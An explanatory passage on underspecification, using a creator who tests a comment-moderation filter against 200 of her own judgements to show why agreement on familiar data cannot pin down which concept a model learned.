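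A small calculation shows how many concepts can fit the same evidence. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as "rude" and "aimed at a person", can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Even if her 200 comments all had different combinations, 824 combinations would remain untested. A concept could include or exclude each of these, so

2⁸²⁴

different concepts would agree with everything she saw. Most of them are absurd, and she can reasonably ignore a concept that makes an exception for one odd combination. But it is her judgement about which concepts are plausible that rules them out, since the outputs fit all of them.

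Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that models can do equally well on data like their training data and still behave differently on other data. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained sets of models to work in different ways and concluded that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

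The owner's agreement with the filter is still useful evidence. If she chose the 200 comments at random, she can be 95% confident that she and the filter disagree on fewer than about 1.5% of similar comments. That may be enough while her videos and viewers stay much the same. It is less reassuring if she starts making videos in another language, or if people start using polite language to harass her guests.

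She can learn more from the same amount of work by listing the concepts the filter might be using and looking for comments that fit some of them but not others. One polite but unwanted request would distinguish "harassing" from "rude and aimed at a person", which another hundred ordinary insults could not do. If the platform allowed her to inspect the model's internal concepts, she might find other possibilities to test.
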